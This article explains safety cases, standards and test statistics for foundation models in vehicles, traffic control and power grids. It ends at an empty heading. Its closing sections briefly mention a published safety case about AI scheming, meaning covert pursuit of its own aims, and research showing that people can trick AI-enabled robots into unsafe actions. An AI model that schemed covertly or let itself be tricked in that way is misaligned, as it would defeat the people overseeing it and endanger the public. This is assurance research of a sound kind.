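# Safety assurance for large foundation models in transport and energy infrastructure: what deployment case studies can and cannot show

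## Where foundation models are used in transport and energy, and what a safety case is

Safety assurance means providing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long done this for aircraft and nuclear reactors. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) also counts traffic-light control and power-grid control among safety-critical systems, meaning systems whose failure can harm people, property or the environment. Foundation models, the general-purpose AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, are now entering cars, traffic control centres and the offices of grid operators. In May 2026 the National Operations Center of Excellence (NOCoE), which supports the agencies that run road networks in the United States, brought together 20 agencies and partner organisations. According to NOCoE's *AI for TSMO Peer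 Exchange Report*, the discussion had moved from whether to use AI to how to fund, govern and staff it.

### Foundation models and the machine learning before them

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that developers train on broad data and that they or others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The training generally uses self-supervision, in which the correct answers come from the data instead of from human labels, as when a model learns to predict a missing word in a sentence. Adaptation can mean fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, or just giving the model a written instruction, known as a prompt. Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" because such a model is incomplete by itself and serves as the base for other systems.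 They also warned that every system built on it inherits its defects.

A language model calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text before it. Nothing in that calculation enforces the laws of physics, so Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, warn that a language model can write a fluent plan for running power stations that no real grid could carry out. A vision-language model takes in images as well as text, so it can answer questions about a camera frame. A vision-language-action model also outputs an action, such as a path for the car or a steering command. DriveGPT4, a system covered in the survey by Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems*, takes sensor data and a question and returns control signals and an explanation.

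Grid models have little to do with language. An electricity network consists of nodes, called buses, joined by lines and transformers. A power-flow calculation uses generation and demand to find the voltage at each bus and the load on each line. An optimal power-flow calculation looks for the cheapest generation that meets demand within the network's operating limits. In *GridSFM*, Bhan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one neural network on 54 grids of 500 to 4,000 buses to approximate optimal power-flow solutions. They then adapted it to two grids outside the training set, using only 100 solved examples and less than 80 minutes on a single graphics processor. GridSFM has 15 million parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion, more than ten thousand times as many, so the case for calling GridSFM a foundation model rests on its breadth rather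 than its size.

How broadly these models apply is also open to question. In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested GridSFM and two other grid models on altered lines, unusual loads and unfamiliar grids. All three lost accuracy when loads fell outside the range in their training data, and GridSFM failed on the grid furthest from its training range. Jolotia and Pareek conclude that such models need new data and computing time for each case outside their training conditions. This conflicts with the results of Bhan and colleagues less than it first appears to, since GridSFM's success on new grids in their work came after fine-tuning.

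The machine learning already used in these sectors does one job at a time. In supervised learning, an engineer trains a network on labelled examples, such as camera images marked "pedestrian", until it can label new images. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards it receives, and researchers have used this to time traffic lights. The early neural networks for optimal power flow each served a single grid, and engineers generally had to retrain them when an outage changed the layout. Traffic-light controllers have a similar limitation. *DGLight* (2026), which adapts a language model to traffic lights, notes that learned controllers often perform worse in cities other than the one they were trained on.

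Narrow models were easier to assure, though. A manufacturer that trains its own pedestrian detector chooses the images, labels and tests for that one task, but it has no say in the training of a language model it buys access to. For this reason, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, separate "upstream" assurance of the model in general from "downstream" assurance of the model in one vehicle. Sharing a base model also creates a risk of common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. If a driving model and the component that checks it are built on the same foundation model, both may misread the same scene.

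### How much authority the model has

A model that is harmless in one role can be dangerous in another. Feakins and colleagues sort automotive uses into four levels: support, risk assessment, real-time assistance with decisions, and real-time control or planning. These levels also apply to traffic management and power grids, though some examples fit only loosely.

At the support level, a wrong output should waste no more than time. Feakins and colleagues give the example of voice recognition for a car's entertainment system. In traffic management, fixed-time control is still the most common way to run signals, and engineers have to enter separate plans by hand for different hours and days. *Chat2SPaT* (2025) presents a tool that lets them manage those plans through a chat. If nobody checked a plan before it took effect, the tool would have far more authority than the support level implies.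 PJM, which operates the transmission system across much of the eastern United States, uses a tool called HyperQ to review applications to connect to the grid. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, explains that HyperQ checks, among other things, whether an applicant has proved control of its site, but does not specify what type of AI model does the checking.

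Risk analysis happens before the system goes into service. Wu and colleagues describe ChatScene, an agent that turns written descriptions of dangerous driving situations into code that recreates them in a simulator. Rojas and colleagues built an agent that diagnoses problems in a simulated power grid after equipment fails. For traffic lights, the nearest equivalent is *EvolveSignal* (2025), in which a language-model agent writes algorithms for fixed signal timings. This is more design work than hazard analysis, but it belongs in this category because engineers can examine the result before any driver encounters it. The typical danger at this level is that the model's output omits a hazard without any sign that something is missing.

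When a model gives real-time advice, its output takes effect only if a person acts on it. A language model may tell the occupants of an automated car why it is turning. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI tools to support grid operators in real time, as Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. In Shanghai, the traffic police run AI agents that suggest changes to lane layouts and to traffic signals across whole districts, according to the state news agency Xinhua in *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026). People have to carry out a lane change, so those suggestions are advice, though slower than "real-time" implies. The same system also adjusts traffic lights automatically. Its authority therefore differs by function, and one label for the whole product can mislead.

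In real-time control, a model's output takes effect without passing through a person. In Talk2Drive, the open-source research system that Feakins and colleagues examined, a language model turns a spoken command into code that actuates the vehicle. Qianlong's *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026) reports that Beijing uses a large AI model to control signal timings at 13 junctions in its Haidian district, the city's first use of such a model for signal control. The examples for the grid come from research, and Rojas and colleagues review prototypes that place language models inside control loops. PJM has ruled out such use for now. "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid", Khan writes.

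How much an error rate matters also depends on the model's authority to act. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that detected and resolved traffic conflicts in simulated intersection data with 83% accuracy. An engineer who checks every suggestion might find that useful, but a model with the same accuracy that controlled traffic without human review would get about one case in six wrong.

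### What a safety case is

The National Academies define harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a car that brakes too late. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system counts as safe when its risk stays below the level that society tolerates in that context. Under this definition, a system can be called safe only for a stated use and a stated level of tolerable risk.

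A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a defined setting. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines it in nearly the same way. The defined setting is called the operating domain. For a vehicle, it covers the roads, speeds and weather in which the vehicle is meant to work, and for a grid tool, the range of grid states.

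Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, has used pedestrian avoidance as an example. In the version reported by UL Standards & Engagement, the vehicle manoeuvres around the pedestrians it detects and stops if it cannot. Suppose the vehicle is a small driverless shuttle, and the claim is that its risk of hitting a pedestrian is tolerably low. The operating domain is a set of named streets, by day, without snow, at up to 30 km/h. The argument and its evidence might then run as follows.

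| Step in the argument | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The shuttle detects pedestrians in its path early enough to act | Detection tests on recordings from the same streets |
| It steers around them where there is room | Trials with dummies on a closed course |
| It stops where there is no room | Braking tests at 30 km/h on wet and dry surfaces |
| It does not drive outside its operating domain | Tests in which the software must refuse to start in snow or darkness |

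Setting the argument out like this makes its weak points easier to see. Steering and stopping both depend on detection, so both fail if the shuttle doesn't detect a pedestrian. Response time also matters, because at 30 km/h the shuttle travels 8.3 metres every second. If the model takes two seconds to produce the right answer, the shuttle travels almost 17 metres before the brakes engage. A test that scores only whether the answer was right would miss this delay. If the operator wants to extend the service into the night, the braking tests still count, but the daytime recordings no longer support the first step.

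Engineers often draw such an argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the ends of the branches. Feakins and colleagues did so for a car steered by a language model, and marked the branches where they found the available evidence incomplete. The main claim can also be a comparison. According to UL Standards & Engagement, a US bill on autonomous trucks, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require manufacturers to argue that their vehicle is at least as safe as one without an automated driving system. Manufacturers would therefore also need evidence about the safety of conventional trucks.

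### The standards

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets basic requirements for functional safety, which concerns harm caused by failures of electronic or programmable equipment. Assessments grade equipment by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and a higher level generally means more redundancy and more rigorous testing. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights at a junction could need SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls could need SIL 4. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, adapts this approach to road vehicles.

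ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault, such as when a camera and its software work as designed but the software fails to recognise a person carrying a mattress. It also covers foreseeable misuse. Faults such as a broken camera cable fall under ISO 26262. Many of the concerns engineers have about foundation models involve harm without a fault, because a model can run exactly as built and still give a wrong answer.

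ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. Its introduction acknowledges that AI is too varied, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee a low enough risk. It instead offers principles that each project has to use to build its own assurance argument. According to ISO, the document covers a vehicle's interactions with AI outside the vehicle but not the development of that AI, so it would not cover the training of a language model that a car reaches over the internet.

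UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. UL published the first edition in 2020 and the third, which added trucks, in March 2023. The standard doesn't prescribe any technology or set a pass mark, so conformity shows that a company's safety argument meets the standard, not that its vehicle has passed a driving test. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Tech, "We're not standardizing the product" (*Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*). The scope text describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case (reproduced by GlobalSpec in *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*).

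Three of these five documents apply only to road vehicles, and UL 4600 excludes anything that works under human supervision. That leaves only IEC 61508 for an AI adviser in a grid control room, and it mainly covers equipment failures.

### What counts as a deployment case study

People use "case study" for several kinds of evidence from practice. One is the bench trial, which runs the model on recorded data, in a simulator or on a laboratory machine. Feakins and colleagues ran one when they gave 30 standard spoken commands to Talk2Drive with four language models. They present the result as proof that certain failures exist and do not estimate how often drivers would meet them. *GENCO* (2026) describes another, in which the developers checked a single neural network for several grid calculations against measurements from the Hydro-Québec grid in Canada. Even with real measurements, such a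 check cannot show what operators would do with the network's answers.

A pilot runs the system in a small part of the real world, as Beijing did at 13 junctions. Qianlong reported that traffic there moved noticeably better but gave no figures.

A fleet record accumulates over normal operation at scale. For robotaxis, it is usually a count of crashes relative to rider-only miles, the distance driven with no human driver in the car. By July 2026, Shanghai's deployment covered more than 1,200 junctions, 15 major road sections and five central areas, where Xinhua reports that average speeds rose by 4.1%, 14.3% and 12% respectively. These figures measure traffic flow and include no collision data, so they cannot support a safety claim, however many junctions they cover. It also matters who keeps the record. *Washington DC deploys AI to monitor AVs* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the city plans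 to monitor autonomous vehicles with its own roadside AI and compare their behaviour with that of human drivers, which would give it data that do not come from the operators.

An incident investigation traces one event back to its causes. It can provide more detail than averages do, but only if the system kept adequate logs. In the power sector, the logs are often inadequate. According to an expert cited in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what inputs an AI system received, what it did and why.

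## What a few cases, or many miles, can prove

One robotaxi crash, 30 trials without a failure and 100 million uneventful miles are all evidence about safety, but they support different claims. One well-documented case is enough to prove an existence claim, which says that a particular failure or success can happen. If a driverless shuttle has once failed to stop for a person in its path, then shuttles of that type can fail in that way. A single successful stop also proves an existence claim, but only that the shuttle can stop, which few people doubted.

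A rate claim sets an upper limit on how often a failure happens per mile, hour or command. It needs a count of failures, a count of the occasions on which a failure could have occurred, and a definition of failure written before counting began. The occasions also have to resemble ordinary use. A transfer claim extends a result from one version, place or task to another. More trials in the original setting do little to support a transfer claim, which needs new tests in the new setting or a good reason to think the differences between the settings don't matter.

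Reports of pilots tend to conflate these claims. Beijing's trial at 13 junctions shows that a large model can time the signals there. Citing it as proof that the model could safely run every junction in the city would add a rate claim and a transfer claim.

### Zero failures in n trials

A run without failures is the best result a test can produce, so it marks the most that a test of a given size can show. Suppose a model fails with the same probability, p, on every trial, and no trial affects another. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The usual cut-off is the value of p at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty fluke. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

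p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Once n reaches about 30, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials, all without failure | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Approximation, 3/n | Chance that a model failing 1 time in 20 would pass them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 21% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | About 1 in 5 million |

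Feakins and colleagues used 30 commands in their bench trial. Even if a model carried out 30 commands perfectly, its true failure rate could still be almost one in ten, so a driver who gave it ten commands a day might see a failure daily. If the model completed 300 trials without a failure, the same driver could still see one every ten days.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The chance that the model is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

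The amount of evidence required also depends on the confidence level. ISO 21448, the standard on harm that occurs without a fault, uses the same formula in an example about automatic emergency braking, with distance driven in place of trials. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that the example uses 67% confidence and that the standard sets no minimum. At 67% the multiplier falls from 3 to about 1.1, so a company can make the same claim after little more than a third of the driving. But a system exactly at the limit of acceptability would then pass one time in three.

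### From trials to miles

The same arithmetic applies to driving if each mile counts as a trial. The best-known example is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers in the US, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by the human rate gives about 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

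That would only show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are better takes much more driving, because it requires detecting a difference between two counts. Suppose the cars' true fatality rate is 20% below the human one. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the cars about 43. A count of 43 typically varies by six or seven through chance alone, so a gap of 11 is only just statistically significant, and half the time the observed gap would be smaller. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80% chance of detecting the improvement requires more than 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% better, it would require 215 billion.

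More frequent events need less driving, as their results for injuries and crashes show:

| What the driving has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

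We can use the crash column to answer the question about deaths only if the mix of crashes stays the same. A car that never scrapes a bumper but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at high speed could have fewer crashes than a human driver but cause more deaths.

The human benchmark is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock treat it as a known constant and say that this makes their mileage estimates too low. The US fatality rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, largely because vehicles improved, so a fleet that takes a decade to match the benchmark may be matching an outdated one. People also fail to report many crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimated true human crash rate of 382 per 100 million miles, twice the reported 190. A company that logs every minor crash would look less safe than it is when compared with the reported rate.

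### From miles to hours

A control room runs continuously, so its failure rate is best measured per hour. For equipment that works continuously, IEC 61508 sets the upper limit for SIL 3 at one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. By the rule of 3/n, showing that a system meets this limit takes about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 3,400 years in one control room.

A fleet operator can accumulate miles faster by adding cars, as robotaxi companies such as Waymo do. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 10,000 cars could cover in six weeks the distance that takes 100 cars more than 12 years. Adding cars works because they have the same software and sensors and drive on similar streets, so a mile in one car is evidence about the rest.

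A country may have only a handful of control rooms, each with its own network, software settings and operating procedures. If 20 grid operators installed the same AI adviser and pooled their records, they would still need about 170 years. Pooling would also assume that results from one network apply to another, but a clean record on a flat network with plenty of gas plants may be weak evidence of safety on a mountainous one that depends on hydropower.

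### The limits of testing

In the early 1990s, rules for civil aircraft required less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing should give even odds that it will run for the same time again. After 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000. To give even odds on a billion hours without failure, the observer must either have watched the program run that long or have started with strong grounds for confidence.

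A developer's good record gives some reason to trust its next system, but less than one might expect. If all n of its previous systems met their target and the observer knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. Even this figure assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, and they knew of no accepted way to measure similarity for software.

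Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. They calculated that if a flight system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They found an exception for slow systems that a computer can test faster than real time. If a program receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the testing would take only 1.3 years.

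An AI adviser in a control room might look like such a system. If it makes one recommendation an hour and each test takes a second, 30 million tests would take one computer just under a year. But the testers would also need 30 million grid situations that resemble what operators will face, in realistic proportions, and a reliable way to judge each recommendation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, make this point about simulated testing in general. Computing is now cheap enough for very long tests, so the main doubt is whether the test set-up and the program that marks the answers can be trusted.

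Littlewood and Strigini disagree with some engineers' conclusion that numerical targets for software are pointless. They think a calculation is useful when it reveals how little anyone knows about a system before deployment. They also reject the fixed limits that other writers have attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How much a test can show depends on the system and on how much testing someone is willing to pay for.

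Their 1993 paper also describes how to reduce the burden by designing the plant so that no single piece of software has to be extremely reliable. Suppose a simple, separate check catches 999 of every 1,000 dangerous recommendations. The adviser can then make one dangerous recommendation in 10,000 hours and the pair still meets the limit of one in 10 million. Showing that the adviser achieves this rate takes 30,000 hours without a dangerous recommendation, or about three and a half years in one control room. Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the check and the adviser fail independently, with no common cause.

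### Using evidence from before the test

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. When failures are rare, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors can justify a complete one. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which doesn't require a complete prior. The assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence can support, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs leads to the lowest confidence.

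Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to the RAND problem. They imagined a company that aims for cars a hundred times safer than human drivers, and an assessor who is 90% confident before any road testing that it has succeeded. In the worst case that fits this belief, the other 10% of the probability is on a fatality rate just above the human one. The odds that the cars are safe enough start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the road test only needs to roughly double them. That takes 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million.

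The method is strict once deaths occur. With 43 deaths on record, the confident assessor would need 79 billion miles to support a claim that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, compared with about 5 billion in the RAND analysis.

The saving in test miles therefore depends on where the initial 90% confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues have in mind a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without using machine learning, and that engineers can verify by established methods. Engineers cannot verify a foundation model this way, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned parameters that nobody can check like a page of code. If the car's safety depends on the model alone, starting with 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver comes close to assuming the conclusion.

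Another way to reduce the test miles needed is to split a rare event into parts. Suppose records show that people step in front of a shuttle no more than once per 1,000 miles. If the shuttle then stops in all of 3,000 staged encounters, it fails in at most about one encounter in 1,000, so it would have at most about one collision per million miles. Showing that by driving alone would take 3 million miles. The method works only if the staged encounters are as hard as real ones. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed this and other ways to shorten road tests and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

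### What breaks the formula

The zero-failure formula is valid only if the trials are independent, the system does not change, the conditions are realistic and the results are complete. Deployments often violate several of these assumptions at once.

Trials are dependent when the outcome of one makes a particular outcome in another more likely. Suppose a shuttle completes 300 trips without failure, ten on each of 30 routes. If the software does the same thing every time it drives a given route, the operator learns no more from ten runs than from one. The effective sample is then 30 trips, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate per trip is 9.5% instead of 1%. Failures can also cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that makes a series of mistakes after a sudden change in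 driving conditions. Failures can cluster across a fleet too, because fog can affect every car in a city on the same morning.

Salako and Zhao studied an assessor who suspects that the trials may be dependent. As failure-free tests accumulated, the assessor's confidence rose for a while and then fell. A very long failure-free run can mean that the system is excellent, but it can also mean that the tests are too easy or that failures are going unnoticed. The longer the run, the more plausible these last two explanations become, since even a good system should have failed by then. A few isolated failures can therefore justify more confidence than none, because they are evidence against those explanations. The exception is software simple enough that it may contain no faults, such as some reactor protection systems. Salako and Zhao do not extend that exception to autonomous vehicles, which rely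 on machine learning. Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires any reliability claim to rest on testing of the same version of the software. Taken strictly, this means that testing must start again after every update, even one that repairs a known fault. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to be this strict. A repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, and the only way they see to rule that out is to run the software again for a long time.

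Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an old version's safety record counts towards a new version. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, which was enough for the confident assessor above. If the assessor is certain that version B is no less safe, B needs no further miles. At 99% certainty, B needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than A needed. B can need more miles than A because the assessor had strong evidence about A's design but is only fairly confident that B is no less safe. If a car or control room uses a model over the internet, the operator may not know when the version changes.

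The same calculation applies when the software stays the same but the operating domain changes, such as when a car moves from one city to another. Littlewood and Strigini note that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" of one environment so as to predict reliability in another. An overall average can also obscure this problem. If a shuttle has driven 300,000 miles without hitting anyone, 3,000 of them at night, its overall record supports a limit of about one collision per 100,000 miles, but its night-time record supports a limit of only one per 1,000. An operator who switched to a night service could rely only on the weaker figure.

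Finally, the published results may not be all the results. If 20 cities each run a 30-trial pilot of a model that fails one time in 20, about four of the pilots will, by luck, have no failures. If only those four cities publish, a reader who pools their results sees 120 trials without a failure and calculates an upper limit of 2.5% on the failure rate, which is half the true rate, even though each report is accurate. Readers can guard against this error only by knowing how many pilots began.

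A single company can produce the same effect by repeating a test until it passes. If its system is exactly at the limit, each attempt has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and after 14 attempts the chance of at least one pass is above 50%. Betschinske and colleagues note that, for the same reason, testers using the standard method must not extend a failed test in the hope of a better result. Some methods are designed for continuous checking, but testers have to choose one before they start.

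### What a single case can establish

In "Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research" (2006), the Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg argues that a single case can support a general conclusion, depending on how the researcher chose it. He describes a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents caused brain damage in workers. It picked a workplace that followed all the safety rules, rather than sampling workplaces at random. If workers suffered damage even there, workers in less careful places probably did too. Flyvbjerg calls this a critical case, and it supports a transfer claim without a large sample.

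The argument works well for failures in transport and energy. One failure under the easiest conditions can be more informative than hundreds of random trials. If a driving model misses a pedestrian on an empty street in clear daylight, engineers have good reason to doubt it in rain and heavy traffic.

A single case is weaker evidence when the system succeeds. By Flyvbjerg's logic, a system that copes with the hardest case should also cope with easier ones, but applying this requires knowing which case is hardest. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will carry 20, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software normally has no such scale of stress and fails on particular combinations of events that are hard to foresee. A driving model might handle a snowstorm and then misread an ordinary lorry with a road sign painted on its side. A pilot in a city's most difficult district is still better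 evidence than one in its easiest, though it doesn't establish how the system will perform elsewhere.

Case studies can also reveal the mechanism behind a failure, which a failure rate cannot. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. AT&T's engineers traced the outage to a misplaced instruction in an update that the company had installed a month earlier on all 114 of its long-distance switches. When one switch restarted, its messages caused its neighbours to restart too. The years of excellent service before the update did not reveal the fault. Once the engineers understood the mechanism, they knew which switches had the fault and how to remove it, without needing to see a second outage.

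Investigators have to study a foundation model's failures by experiment, because there is no faulty line of code to find. They can feed the recorded inputs back into the model, change one feature at a time and see when the output changes. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian only when the sun is low behind them, engineers can look for that condition in other cities and test later versions of the model under it. The logs therefore have to record both the model's inputs and which version was running.

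## Assuring a model that was built for every purpose

Testing alone can rarely show that a system is safe enough, so a safety case also draws on records of how engineers built the system. For a machine-learning component, these records cover why the engineers chose the training data, what requirements the model had to meet and how they checked the result. A company that puts a foundation model into a car or a control room has few such records, because another company trained the model.

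### From hazard to release

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) sets out a University of York method that shows what a full set of records looks like. The method divides assurance into six stages and 17 activities. Each stage ends with a written argument, and together these arguments form the safety case for the machine learning component.

The method starts from the hazards of the whole system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a satellite that uses a neural network to spot wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the system must detect 95% of the active fires that the satellite captures in its area and locate each to within 200 metres. In the first two AMLAS stages, scoping and safety requirements, engineers work out how much of this performance depends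 on the network and write requirements for the network.

In the third stage, data management, engineers use those requirements to specify what the data must contain for it to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A fire detector might need pictures of small fires, fires under smoke and hot bare ground that resembles a fire. Engineers train the model in the fourth stage and verify it in the fifth on data that had no influence on the training. In the sixth stage they install it in the larger system and test the two together. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the same stages to a component that detects pedestrians for emergency braking.

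This chain lets engineers correct a hazard during training. Habli and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning system that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Sudden large changes in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can harm the patient. The first version recommended such a change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The developers added a penalty for large changes to the training objective and gave the model information about how the dose was changing. The figure fell to 8%, still more than twice the clinicians' rate, but the developers could trace the improvement to a specific change in training that addressed the hazard.

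### Where the chain breaks

An operator that adapts a general-purpose model runs into trouble at every stage.

| AMLAS stage | Developer of a purpose-built pedestrian detector | Operator that adapts a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Knows everything the detector is meant to do | Knows the intended task, but the model can do much else |
| Safety requirements | Writes them before training | Writes them after the supplier has trained the model |
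| Data management | Chooses images to match the requirements | Chooses only the fine-tuning examples, if any |
| Model learning | Can change the training to remove a hazard | Can change the prompt or fine-tune |
| Verification | Can keep test images out of the training data | Often cannot tell whether the supplier trained on them |
| Deployment | Decides when the model changes | May receive a changed model from the supplier |

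Losing control of the data affects most of the later stages. Conventional software has a written specification of what each part should do. The National Academies point out that a learned component has no such document and its training examples serve as its specification. An operator who has never seen those examples can still test the model, but cannot argue that the supplier trained it for the hazards in question.

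Fine-tuning restores some control, since the operator chooses the extra examples and can match them to requirements. But Feakins and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Qi and others that fine-tuning on apparently harmless data, such as mathematical symbols, can have unintended consequences. An operator who fine-tunes a model to recognise local road signs would therefore need to retest behaviour unrelated to signs.

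The operator also cannot make up for missing data by inspecting the model. According to the National Academies, the scale of foundation models and their training data has made it virtually impossible to explain an output or trace it to its causes. If an operator can download a model's weights (its learned parameters), it can keep a fixed copy and run experiments on it. With a closed model, the operator may be able to do little more than send inputs and read outputs.

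ISO/PAS 8800, the standard on AI in road vehicles, has only a few short passages on value alignment, which it defines as behaviour in line with human values and with what people expect the system to do. Feakins and colleagues examined the methods it suggests. Training the model on human feedback is expensive, and generally only the supplier can do it. The operator can more easily write instructions telling the model how to behave, but Feakins and colleagues consider this untested in safety-critical settings. They note that some writers liken it to "a fox guarding the henhouse", since the model that might misbehave also has to interpret the instructions.

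Listing the possible inputs is difficult even for a narrow model. The National Academies explain that it is hard to say what a training set of camera images covers, because images have so many pixels that each one is far from every other. But the developer of a pedestrian detector can at least specify the camera, the streets and the weather. A foundation model's range of environments is implicit in its enormous training set. If the system also accepts spoken instructions, the inputs include anything a passenger might say. DARPA, the US defence research agency, calls directing robots by natural language in open environments a critical challenge for safety assurance. Some inputs will also be hostile. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) warns that people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions.

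Finally, the supplier may change the model after the operator has tested it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that such changes undermine traditional certification's assumption that the approved configuration stays fixed. A contract could require the supplier to keep the tested version available. The test evidence would then continue to apply for as long as the supplier ran that version, but the operator would still lack the missing information about training.

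Suppliers could close part of the gap by giving customers a component safety case, setting out what they claim about the model, under what conditions and on what evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, report that developers of the most advanced models do not currently make such documents available for this use. To study how a customer might use one, Barrett and colleagues invented a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They adapted a safety case that Google DeepMind had published about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims. A car maker would need a different document, covering matters such as response times and errors on road scenes.

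The problem extends beyond advanced language models. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *An end to end view of AI safety* finds that organisations buying AI tools often lack the information they need to assess risk meaningfully. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), which reviews research on auditing AI systems built from several suppliers' parts, also concludes that deployers lack adequate ways to examine the safety problems they inherit.

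### Why a good general score is not enough

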